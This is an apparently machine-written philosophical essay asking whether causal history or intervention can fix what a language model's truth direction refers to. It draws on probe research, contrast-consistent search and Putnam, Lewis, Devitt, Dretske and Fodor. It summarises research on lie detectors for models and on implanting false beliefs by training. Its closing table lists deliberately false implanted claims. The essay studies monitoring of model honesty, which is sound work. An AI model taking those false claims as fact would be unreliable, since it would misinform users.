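# Can causal history or intervention fix what a language model's truth feature refers to?

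## Truth directions and the question of what they refer to

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal state space along which true and false statements separate. Researchers have reported such directions in many models since 2022, and some hope to use them to build lie detectors, which could flag a model when it asserts a statement that its internal state marks as false. Whether such a detector would work depends on what the direction stands for. It might stand for truth, or for another property that correlates with truth in the statements researchers tested, such as being widely asserted.

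Philosophers call a state that represents something a vehicle, and what it represents its content. Here the vehicle is a direction, or sometimes a region, in the model's state space. Its content determines when it is correct. Suppose a short circuit drives a car's fuel gauge to "full" while the tank is empty. The needle is wrong if it measures fuel, but right if it measures the voltage in the wire behind it. Watching the needle more closely will not settle which it measures, and a similar difficulty arises for truth directions.

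### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each list, using information from the tokens before it. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. Each of its activations has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers usually record the activation at or near the end of a statement. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that information in these models flows only forward, so the activation for the first word of "The earth is round" contains no information about the last word.

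A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect statements whose truth values they know, run each one through the model, record the activation h, and fit the classifier to the labels. The linear probe that Poulis and colleagues use subtracts the average activation μ and computes

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w until p is high for true statements and low for false ones, and the resulting w is the truth direction at that layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the truth direction geometrically, as the perpendicular to a flat surface that divides true statements from false ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, presents the linear representation hypothesis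 that models encode high-level concepts as directions. The success of such a simple classifier fits this hypothesis.

To test whether the probe itself creates the truth direction, Bao and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is 1 when every true statement ranks above every false one and 0.5 at chance. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.58 for the random network and reached 1.0 for the trained one, so the separation between true and false statements comes from the model's training.

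A feature that separates true statements from false ones does not necessarily represent truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b using plain affirmative sentences. At one layer, the probes correctly classified 82% of unfamiliar scientific statements but only 37% of statements in a companion set of negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Later work traces part of this failure to the model and part to the layer. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative sentences did not beat chance on negated ones in any of the six topics tested in Llama-2-7B, but did so in all six in the far more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the 8B model, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe at layer 4 was almost perfect on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", but probes at layers 4 to 10 ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards. The layer 4 probe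 was therefore plainly using a feature other than truth. The problem cleared up in the middle layers.

### Contrast-consistent search and its symmetry

Probes of this kind inherit whatever is wrong with the human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without labels and to rely on logic instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes–no questions. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It records the activations of both and subtracts the average of each group, which is meant to hide the bare difference between a text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". It then looks for a linear probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

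[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards pushing one of the two towards zero. Across ten datasets and five of the six models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. (The average leaves out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets.)

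Nothing in the loss settles which end of the direction means "true". To see this, replace every output p by 1 − p. Inside the consistency term, p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) becomes

(1 − p(x⁺)) − p(x⁻) = −[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))],

and squaring removes the minus sign, so this term never changes. The confidence term becomes min{1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}². If the pair is perfectly consistent, then 1 − p(x⁺) equals p(x⁻) and 1 − p(x⁻) equals p(x⁺). The same two numbers appear in the opposite order, and their minimum stays the same.

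Swapping p for 1 − p slightly changes the original loss when a pair is slightly inconsistent. For example, if p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 before the swap and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, treat this as an unmotivated quirk and repair it by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With that repair, the swap leaves the loss unchanged, at 0.02 in the example. The swapped probe is just as easy to build, since reversing the sign of a linear probe's weights and bias turns p into 1 − p.

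Burns and colleagues knew that the loss does not determine which end is true and which is false. In their evaluations they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also sketched a way to decide without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction is false, and the end where the conjunction lands is the false end.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of questions, so the problem extends beyond choosing between two names. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it lacks it, and consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two outputs sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is also zero. The property could be whether the question contains an even number of letters.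 A second theorem shows that any probe can be made to match an arbitrary classifier, by flipping its answers on the questions where the two differ, without changing the repaired loss.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training a linear probe on real activations will find them. The experiments provide some evidence that it can. When the researchers appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews' sentiment, and many CCS runs instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review positive or negative, the methods seemed to recover Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might only detect whether the words "positive" and "negative" match in two places.

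Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals one. Requiring consistency with all the laws of probability would rule out some properties, but any coherent person's beliefs would still pass, whether or not those beliefs are true.

### Putnam's permutation argument

This problem has an older and more general form in the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam argued that fixing the truth value of every sentence in a language does not fix what its words refer to. For example, a world might contain only a cat, a cherry and a boulder, named "Tom", "Red" and "Grey". We can reassign "Tom" to the cherry, "Red" to the boulder and "Grey" to the cat. If we also adjust the predicates to match, every sentence keeps its truth value, even though every name now refers to a different object.

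| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Red" | the cherry | the boulder |
| "Grey" | the boulder | the cat |
| "is a cat" | applies to the cat | applies to the cherry |
| "outweighs" | boulder over cat, boulder over cherry, cat over cherry | cat over cherry, cat over boulder, cherry over boulder |

"Tom is a cat" is true on both the ordinary reading and the permuted one, where "Tom" names the cherry and "is a cat" applies to the cherry. "Red is a cat" is false on both readings. "Grey outweighs Tom" is true on both, because the adjusted "outweighs" includes the pair of cat and cherry. In general, an object falls under a predicate on the ordinary reading exactly when its replacement falls under the adjusted predicate on the permuted one. Sentences with "and", "not", "some" and "all" depend only on such facts, so they keep their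 truth values too. Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call this the push-through construction and describe it as a trivial result of model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations.

Considering possible situations does not help fix reference either. In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) proves that, unless all the predicates are trivial, a second interpretation exists that disagrees with the first but makes the same sentences true in each possible world. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, retell Putnam's illustration, in which a reinterpreted "cat" refers to cherries in some worlds, cats in others and quarks in the rest, while "A cat is on a mat" stays true in the same worlds. The natural answer is that causal links tie "cat" to cats, but Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference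 is itself more theory that can be reinterpreted.

In a neural network, internal states take the place of words. A permuted interpretation systematically reassigns their contents while preserving every relation inside the system. The simplest case for a truth direction is the inverted interpretation, which swaps the "true" and "false" ends and takes whatever internal state goes with "and" to mean "or". Statements and their negations still sit at opposite ends. A compound that was true only when both parts were true is now false only when both parts are false, which is how "or" behaves. The conjunction test that Burns and colleagues sketched therefore works only if the meaning of "and" is already fixed. But interpreters usually take the meanings of a model's inputs and outputs, its periphery, as given and ask only about the states in between.

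### Four statements

A permuted interpretation changes everything at once. A more ordinary worry leaves the rest of the interpretation alone and replaces only truth, with a property that resembles it. Four statements show the difference:

- "Paris is in France", a truth everyone accepts.
- "Rome is in Brazil", a falsehood everyone rejects.
- "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", which is false but widely repeated.
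- "Lightning can strike the same place twice", which is true but which a familiar proverb denies.

A statement is "textually endorsed" if the training text mostly asserts or implies it. Real text contains corrections of both myths, but the example assumes that repetitions outnumber the corrections.

| Statement | True? | Textually endorsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes |
| Rome | no | no |
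| Great Wall | no | yes |
| Lightning | yes | no |

The two columns agree on Paris and Rome and differ on the other two. A probe trained and tested only on statements like the first two will score perfectly whichever property it has found. The CCS loss doesn't distinguish the two properties either. If we pair each statement with its negation and give the two opposite marks, both columns reach a loss of zero.

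An obvious next step is to test the Great Wall statement, but a result that marks it as true would be ambiguous. The direction could stand for textual endorsement and be correct, or it could stand for truth and be mistaken because the model was trained on misleading text, which misleads people too. The activations are identical in both cases. It would be more informative if the direction followed truth on the last two statements, against what most text says. A defender of textual endorsement would then have to explain why the feature errs and why its errors favour the truth.

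### Rival contents

A rival content is a property other than truth that matches truth on the cases tested. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven candidates, such as being true and easy to verify online, being true or in a textbook, and being believed by a particular person. Four rivals matter most here.

The first reading is textual endorsement. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave models false claims, either in the prompt or by further training on documents that presented them as true, and then applied truth probes. Probes trained on a topic-classification dataset rated the implanted falsehoods as true, strongly on multiple-choice questions and more moderately on chat transcripts. Changing the text changed the feature, as the endorsement reading predicts, but a feature for truth in a misinformed model would change in the same way.

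Another candidate referent is what informed humans believe. The four statements cannot separate this from truth, since informed people know that the Wall is invisible from the Moon and that lightning can strike the same place twice. Only cases where the experts are wrong or nobody knows the answer could separate the two, and nobody can label those cases reliably. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the related difficulty that a probe may capture its makers' labelling choices and miss what the model has stored.

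The direction might also track what the speaker in the context believes. Text comes from people with conflicting opinions, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures or famous individuals would be useful for predicting it. Such features would satisfy the consistency conditions as well as knowledge does. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. One of its datasets has the model play a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not voice it. A probe that tracks the character's belief will then label the false answer true and the correct answer false.

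Finally, the direction could track how likely the model is to say "true", or to produce the statement at all. Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones, so this is easy to confuse with tracking truth. Von Klinski and colleagues separated them by showing the model examples under a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more likely than the right one on the next question. A third test pitted giving correct answers against following a formatting instruction. Each of the eight published probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests. But output probability does not explain every result. When Burns and colleagues arranged prompts so that one model's outputs carried little information, CCS classified product reviews with 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

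Better training data can rule out particular rival candidates for what a probe tracks. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three of their tests. But they were trying to detect what the model's default assistant persona believes, and they discarded every question on which that persona's answer disagreed with the facts, so truth and the assistant's opinion always coincide on the remaining questions.

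### Two challenges for any anchor

If the way a direction classifies statements as true or false cannot fix its content, something else might, such as what causes the direction to activate, what training selected it for, how it affects the model's actions, or what happens when researchers intervene on it. Two standard interventions are steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs, and ablation, which removes the component of the activations along the direction.

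Each candidate has to deal with both permuted interpretations and rival contents, which require different responses. More test statements cannot rule out a permuted interpretation, because it agrees with the ordinary one about every relation inside the system. An anchor must supply a relation between the vehicle and the world that holds under the ordinary assignment of contents but fails under the permuted one. It also needs a reason to think that this relation determines what a state represents.

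A rival content usually differs from truth in some cases, as textual endorsement does about the Great Wall and lightning. An anchor rules out the rival by selecting truth in those cases, even when the direction itself classifies a statement wrongly, because a feature that represents truth must be able to misrepresent it.

Solving one of these problems may not solve the other. A causal chain running from Paris through travellers and writers to the training text may be enough to rule out the reading on which an internal state is about cherries. But because that chain passes through the text, it doesn't rule out textual endorsement as what the truth feature refers to. Conversely, a flawless set of test statements could separate truth from all four rivals and still not rule out the permuted readings, because whoever compiles the set has already decided what the statements are about.

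## The causal reply to Putnam's permutation argument

An obvious reply to Putnam is that causal history settles what a word refers to. People learned to use the word "cat" by dealing with cats, and no comparable history ties the word to cherries. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, calls this idea the Causal Constraint. It requires the right interpretation of a language to respect the appropriate causal connections between words and objects, so an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries violates it. If the reply works for words, it might also work for a truth direction, whose content would then depend on its causal connections.

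### "Just more theory"

Putnam rejected the causal reply in *Models and Reality* (1980), *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) and other works. A causal theory of reference consists of sentences, such as "A word refers to whatever causes people to use it in the appropriate way". We can add these sentences to everything else we believe, but the enlarged theory also has permuted interpretations, which reassign "causes" and "refers" along with "cat". The causal theory is therefore "just more theory" and doesn't rule out the permuted interpretations. According to Devitt's *On Determining Reference* (1997), Putnam found it as puzzling how "causes" could have a unique referent as how "cat" could. Putnam wrote that supposing the word simply attaches itself to causation meant holding "a magical theory of reference".

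Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, agrees that adding sentences to a theory cannot fix what its words refer to. If our words referred to whatever would make our total theory true, almost any world with enough things in it could satisfy almost any consistent theory, because we could choose the referents to suit. Adding causal sentences would produce a longer theory that is just as easy to satisfy. A consistent theory could then hardly ever be false, which Lewis finds incredible, so he concludes that something other than our theory must constrain reference.

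### A sentence and a filter

Devitt argued in 1983 that Putnam's answer begs the question, and Lewis later took up the point. A causal constraint requires an interpretation to respect causation itself, not to make the causal theory come out true.

The small world of the cat, the cherry and the boulder shows the difference. Suppose the cat causes people to use "Tom", the cherry "Red", and the boulder "Grey". We add the predicate "causes the use of" to the language, along with names for the three words. The permutation rearranges the three objects but leaves the words fixed.

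We can then write the constraint as an extra sentence that every acceptable interpretation must make true:

Tom causes the use of "Tom", Red causes the use of "Red", and Grey causes the use of "Grey".

Or we can write it as a filter on interpretations, where I(n) is the object that interpretation I assigns to the name n:

Accept I only if, for every name n, I(n) causes the use of n.

| | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
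|---|---|---|
| "Tom" refers to | the cat | the cherry |
| "causes the use of" applies to | cat and "Tom", cherry and "Red", boulder and "Grey" | cherry and "Tom", boulder and "Red", cat and "Grey" |
| Is the added sentence true? | yes | yes |
| Does the object assigned to "Tom" cause the use of "Tom"? | yes, the cat does | no, the cherry does not |

Three objects can be arranged in six ways, including the original. The added sentence is true on all six interpretations, because each rearrangement also changes what "causes" applies to, but only one interpretation passes the filter. The results differ because "causes" is one of the words being interpreted in the sentence, while in the filter we use it to talk about the world, and reinterpreting a predicate does not make the cherry a cause of anything.

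Putnam could ask what fixes the reference of "causes" in the statement of the filter. Lewis describes this exchange as a game that the defender of determinate reference cannot win. If the defender repeats the causal account, the challenger objects that the argument is circular. If the defender offers a different account, the challenger asks the same question about its words. Lewis replies that the causal account may still be correct, and that the words that state it may refer because of the very constraint they describe.

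Putnam understood the reply. Devitt quotes Putnam's 1983 summary of it, in which the realist thinks that "reference is fixed by causation itself", and not by a conceptual connection between the words "reference" and "causation". But Putnam then accused the realist of begging the question. The philosopher Ernest Sosa called the result an impasse. Devitt disagrees, arguing that Putnam only repeated the original dismissal.

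Lewis suggests that the dismissal still attracts people because they are tempted to think we make a theory of reference true by deciding to use our words as it describes. As Putnam put it in 1980, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If that were right, every constraint would be one more stipulation, and so one more sentence to reinterpret. Lewis thinks the paradox refutes this view, since our thoughts and words do not settle how reference gets settled.

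Lewis also notes an inconsistency in Putnam's position. Putnam allowed that people who believe in a supernatural grasp of objects would escape the argument, and objected only that their view was unscientific. But a theory of supernatural grasping also consists of sentences, so if permutation makes the causal theory useless, it should make this theory useless too.

### Who the argument works against

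Button and Walsh agree with the critics about ordinary objects. They point out that if causation does fix reference, then reinterpreting the word "causation" is merely misinterpreting it. They are less confident about mathematics, where it is hard to say what ties "27" to the number 27. Button notes that a permutation can rearrange only the numbers and leave everything with a causal role in place. A causal constraint would allow every interpretation built this way. Researchers also test truth directions on arithmetic, so a causal constraint may not restrict how that part of their test material is interpreted.

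In the same book, Button nonetheless defends Putnam against one opponent, whom he calls the external realist. This realist believes that a theory could be ideal by every test we could apply and still be radically false. Wildman (2014), in the review *Tim Button*, sets out the argument. The external realist has to be able to set all appearances aside and ask whether they match the world beyond them. All empirical content then belongs to the appearances. The claim that causation fixes reference is meant to connect the appearances to that world, so it can have no empirical content, and invoking it amounts to invoking magic.

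Even if this argument succeeds, it does little to undermine a causal account of a truth direction. Researchers who say that one activation causes another mean something they can test by changing the first and observing the second. They need not believe that all possible evidence might be misleading. Devitt adds that Putnam's argument threatens only a theory of truth as correspondence between words and things, not the mind-independent existence of cats and stones.

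### Natural properties

Lewis did not choose causation as his constraint on reference because he thought causal theories fail in some cases. He preferred a view on which speakers associate words with descriptions that may mention causes. A speaker might associate "beech", for instance, with the description "the trees that are the source of my uses of 'beech'". Lewis accepted that this view is just more theory, so he needed a different constraint.

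Lewis found the constraint in the referents. Most classes of things are arbitrary collections, and only a few group things by objective similarity. On Lewis's view, the more natural a class is, the more eligible it is to be what a word refers to. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, which form a more natural class than green things. "Grue" things, the standard example of a class with a contrived property, are less natural still. On one definition, a thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and green, or not examined by then and blue. The basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the basic ones. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between natural referents and making our total theory true. *Lewis on magnetism*,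 a reply to two of his commentators, points out that the constraint is meant to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true.

The proposal is independent of us in the way Lewis wanted, since similarities in nature don't depend on what we stipulate. He also argues that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts it, because physics aims to discover which properties are basic. Putnam called talk of elite classes "spooky". Button objects that the constraint sounds like an article of faith. Two different sets of properties might each describe the world completely, and nobody has explained what determines how natural a given property is. Lewis concedes that some deviant readings would survive. In an example from W. V. Quine, a word that we translate as "rabbit" might instead refer to undetached parts of rabbits, which Lewis thinks are only slightly less eligible as referents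 than rabbits, if at all.

For a truth direction, naturalness would count against the arbitrary classifiers that Farquhar and colleagues showed could satisfy the consistency loss. It does little to rule out the inverted interpretation, since falsehood is the negation of truth and so about equally natural. Textual endorsement might even be more natural than truth, because it is a fact about which sentences people wrote and how often, whereas true statements about geography, medicine and arithmetic have no obvious physical feature in common. A defender of naturalness could answer that truth is a simple notion once we have reference, but the constraint was meant to explain reference.

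### The researcher's language and the model's

van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, an article that shares its title with Lewis's, argues that no such metaphysics is needed, because the paradox depends on treating our own language as if it were foreign. He imagines anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. Putnam's argument shows that they may never reach a unique translation, which should surprise nobody. It becomes alarming only when we apply it to ourselves, and then it faces a dilemma. If we cannot describe the things in the world, we cannot specify any assignment of words to them, permuted or otherwise. If we can describe them, we can also say which assignments are wrong. One that gives "cat" anything but the cats is wrong.

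He thinks the argument rests on confusing the existence of an assignment with our ability to pick one out. A perfect mathematical sphere has many possible coordinate systems, but nobody can pick out a point as its north pole, because no point differs from any other. We can do so on Earth because we have independent ways of identifying a spot. Similarly, the loss in contrast-consistent search doesn't distinguish between the two ends of a direction, but a researcher who knows that Paris is in France has an independent way to tell them apart.

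Van Fraassen says this response works only for a language we already speak, so it doesn't help the anthropologists. Someone who probes a language model is in both situations. The model's internal states are like the foreign language, but the words "cat", "causes" and "true" in the researcher's description belong to a language the researcher already speaks. The inverted interpretation also depends on that language. We can propose that the "true" end stands for falsehood only if "falsehood" keeps its usual meaning. If its meaning changed along with the model's contents, we would have no rival interpretation to consider.

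So the researcher can apply a causal filter to the model without first proving that "causes" refers to causation. Permuting the contents of the model's states doesn't affect the filter, because the filter isn't one of those states. The model might also represent the causal theory of reference internally, and that representation could be permuted like any other, but the researcher isn't relying on it.

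One possible filter accepts a reading only if true statements push the activation towards the end it labels "true". If "Paris is in France" pushes the activation towards one end and "Rome is in Brazil" pushes it towards the other, the ordinary reading passes and the inverted reading fails. This assumes that the words in the model's input mean what they mean in English, which is a claim about the language being interpreted. The assumption is reasonable because the model learned those words from English text, but it is itself a causal hypothesis.

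Some deviant readings of the input would be harmless. Putnam argued in 1989 that "A cat is on a mat" and its reinterpretation describe the same event, since they are true in the same possible worlds, so nothing can be causally connected to one and not the other. Devitt answers that even if the events were the same, cats and cherries would still have different causes and effects. This answer hardly matters for a truth direction, because the direction responds to whole statements. If two readings assign different referents to "cat" but the same truth value to every sentence, the direction should mark the same statements as true under both. The inverted reading gives every statement the opposite truth value from the ordinary one, and the filter can exclude it.

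A sceptic can still ask what makes the researcher's own word "causes" refer to causation. Schweizer, in *External Reference and Residual Magic*, argues that appealing to causal connections only pushes the problem back a level, because nothing in the head gives us access to those connections either. Lewis similarly concedes that explaining the reference of words by the content of thoughts would relocate the problem.

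The causal reply only postpones the doubt in this general form. But the doubt now applies equally to a description of a fuel gauge and to the sceptic's own word "permutation", so it cannot show that the content of a truth direction is less determinate than that of the gauge's needle. The just-more-theory argument therefore fails as an objection to interpreting models in particular. The researcher still has the anthropologists' ordinary difficulty of working out what a foreign system's states stand for, but has far better evidence than recordings, being able to choose the model's inputs and examine its training text.

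### Which causal relation counts

That evidence can show which causal relations hold between a direction and the world, but not, by itself, which of them makes the direction stand for something. By 1997 Devitt thought his original reply was incomplete for this reason. The word "cat" is causally connected to cats, but also to dogs and much else. We could define a relation, reference*, that depends on a different causal relation and links "cat" to dogs. Both relations are definite, and a causal filter could use either. A defender of the causal theory therefore has to explain why reference matters and reference* doesn't.

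Devitt answers that reference helps to explain why people think and act as they do. For example, a woman sees a cat called Nana, thinks "I love that cat" and strokes the cat. The fact that her thought is about cats helps to explain why seeing Nana produced it and why she reached for Nana. Interpreting the thought as being about dogs does not explain either of these things.

For a truth direction, the competing relations already exist. When a model processes "Paris is in France", the resulting activation is caused by the prompt, by the model's weights and, through the training text, by Paris itself. Putnam argued that our interests, and nothing in the world, determine which factor we call "the cause" and which we treat as background. Devitt is willing to grant this as long as nature provides some basis for distinguishing a name's causal link to its bearer from its links to other things, though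 he admits he has nothing interesting to say about what that basis is. He also points out that Putnam's objection would count equally against every causally explained property in psychology, economics and history.

Even the right causal chain may lead to several candidates. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, from the Latin for "as". A cat that causes someone to say "cat" is also a feline and a mammal, and Devitt doubts that causal history alone can determine which of these the word refers to. The same problem arises for a truth feature, because truth and its rival contents all apply to statements like "Paris is in France". The causal relation that fixes reference must also allow for error, because a direction that stood for everything that pushed its activation towards "true" could never be wrong.

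## What causes a truth feature to activate

According to a causal theory of content, a state represents what causes it, or what it covaries with, under suitable conditions. Picking out the right cause is hard when a model learns only from text, because the truth of "Paris is in France" can affect the model only through what people wrote. Truth and textual endorsement differ for common misconceptions about the Great Wall and lightning, so a causal theory must determine which of the two the direction represents. The philosophers Saul Kripke, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor each developed an account that bears on this problem.

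### Chains of use

Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of uses. Someone first attaches the name to a thing, other people learn the name from them, and later speakers refer to that thing even if they know almost nothing about it. A person who believes only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when using his name.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, according to which Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he still says something false about Peano, because he got the name through a chain of uses that goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same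 sentence in sand would not refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on the sentence may be more like Luke than like the ants, because people had already used its input to refer to things. They don't claim to have settled the question, which depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers.

Kripke also required that whoever receives a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the objection and answered that the intention cannot be very demanding, since children refer to things without thinking about their speech community. But they leave open whether a model can have even that intention.

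*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to a similar argument by Steffen Koch, denies that training continues a chain of use. Training uses posts as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books assert. On this view, a model's output can still be true or false, as a thermostat's display can, because the model's designers meant it to produce true sentences. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects more mildly that appealing to an inherited history of use does not fully describe how a model's words are grounded.

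This debate concerns the words a model produces, but a truth direction is not a word, and nobody passed it on to the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) distinguish whether a model's text refers to things and has truth conditions from whether its activations do. A model's words might refer because of their history even if its internal states represented nothing.

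Even if chains of use fix what the words in a statement refer to, they don't distinguish its being true from its being endorsed in text. A direction that makes a model answer "true" need not inherit its content from the word, even though people have long used the word for truth, because a state can prompt a word without sharing its meaning. If a shop assistant calls fish "fresh" whenever the date on the label has not passed, the state that prompts the word tracks the date rather than the fish's freshness.

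### Covariation

Dretske started from natural signs. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer reading carries information about temperature. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p given the state is 1, provided certain background conditions hold. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. This approach suits research on probes, because a probe that predicts a property from activations shows that the activations carry information about it.

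It is less useful for choosing between properties that usually occur together. Suppose researchers test a direction on 1,000 statements. Of these, 480 are true and endorsed, like the Paris statement; 480 are neither, like Rome; 20 are endorsed but not true, like the Great Wall; and 20 are true but not endorsed, like lightning. The direction marks 505 as true: all 480 of the Paris kind, 15 of the Great Wall kind and 10 of the lightning kind.

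| Candidate content | Marked statements that have the property | Probability given the mark |
|---|---|---|
| True | 480 + 10 = 490 | 490/505 ≈ 0.970 |
| Textually endorsed | 480 + 15 = 495 | 495/505 ≈ 0.980 |
| True or textually endorsed | 480 + 15 + 10 = 505 | 505/505 = 1 |

By Dretske's standard, the mark carries neither the information that a statement is true nor that the text endorses it. By the weaker standard it carries both, since only half of the 1,000 statements are true and only half are endorsed. Choosing the more probable property would favour endorsement by one percentage point, but a slightly different set of test statements could reverse the order.

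Dretske's standard also seems to rule out error. If a state carries the information that p whenever it occurs, it never occurs when p is false. Dretske therefore added a learning period, so that a state represents that p if it carried the information that p at the end of the period in which the system acquired the state. Later activations when p is false then count as mistakes.

If this proposal favours any answer for a language model, it favours textual endorsement. The Great Wall myth is in the training text, so a direction that responds to the myth does so during the learning period as well as after it. If the direction follows the text closely, its activation at the end of training carries the information that the text endorses a statement, not that the statement is true. It is also unclear when the learning period ends, because developers go on to train models on conversations, corrected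 answers and new documents. They could finish with a stage of carefully checked statements, which would remove the actual misfires. But a myth slipped into that stage would probably have caused a misfire, so the direction might still be sensitive to the same things as before.

### The disjunction problem and asymmetric dependence

The last row of the table illustrates the disjunction problem. Dogs cause people to think "dog", but so do foxes in poor light. If the thought represents whatever causes it, it represents dogs or foxes, and a person who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. In the same way, if a direction stands for "true or textually endorsed", its activation on the Great Wall example is not an error.

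Some of the causes that a theory must exclude involve no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of asking someone what kind of animal Fido is. The question brings dogs to mind, but the person has no false belief. Truth probes may respond to such causes too. *Believe It or Not* broke one probe's direction into more interpretable components and found one that responds to classification labels, especially words such as "True" and "False", which a model can process in a list of labels without judging anything.

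Fodor proposed a solution called asymmetric dependence in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Roughly, a thought means "dog" if dogs cause it and other things cause it only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if those other things didn't. For example, foxes in poor light cause the thought only because they look like dogs. Foxes would stop causing it if dogs did, but dogs would still cause it if better light stopped foxes from doing so. The thought is therefore about dogs, and applying it to a fox is an error.

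We can apply this test to a truth direction by imagining two changes:

- Writers stop caring about the facts and agree on falsehoods, and the model trains on what they write. Being true no longer makes a statement more likely to activate the direction, but being endorsed still does.
- Retraining makes the direction insensitive to what the text endorses. Truth then loses its influence too, because it has no other route into a text-only model.

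The link with truth therefore depends on the link with endorsement, and not the other way round. On Fodor's account, this means the direction stands for textual endorsement, so it is not in error when it marks the Great Wall statement as true and the lightning statement as false.

However, the same argument seems to show that nobody ever thinks about dogs. Dogs affect our thoughts only through their effects on our senses, such as the light that reaches our eyes, so the link between our thoughts and dogs depends on the link between our thoughts and these effects. Fodor answered that a dog can affect the senses in an open-ended variety of ways, that the thought depends on no single one of them, and that they have only the dog in common. Someone who thinks the feature refers to truth could similarly point out that a fact can reach a model through a direct statement, a translation, a news report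 or a calculation.

This answer is less convincing for text. The sensory effects of dogs may have nothing in common except that dogs cause them, but we can describe textual endorsement without mentioning truth, by counting what documents assert. This count leaves out statements that nobody has written down, such as one giving the product of two long numbers. To cover these, endorsement must include what the text implies, and implication is usually defined in terms of truth, on which premises imply a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are. A defender of endorsement would have to replace this definition with an account of which conclusions people or models tend to draw.

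### Changing the text and leaving the world alone

Researchers can test these accounts by changing text, since they can't change past events. *Believe It or Not* used 24 false claims, sorted into four classes by how plausible they would be to a model.

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
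| Before the model's training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| After the model's training data ended | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

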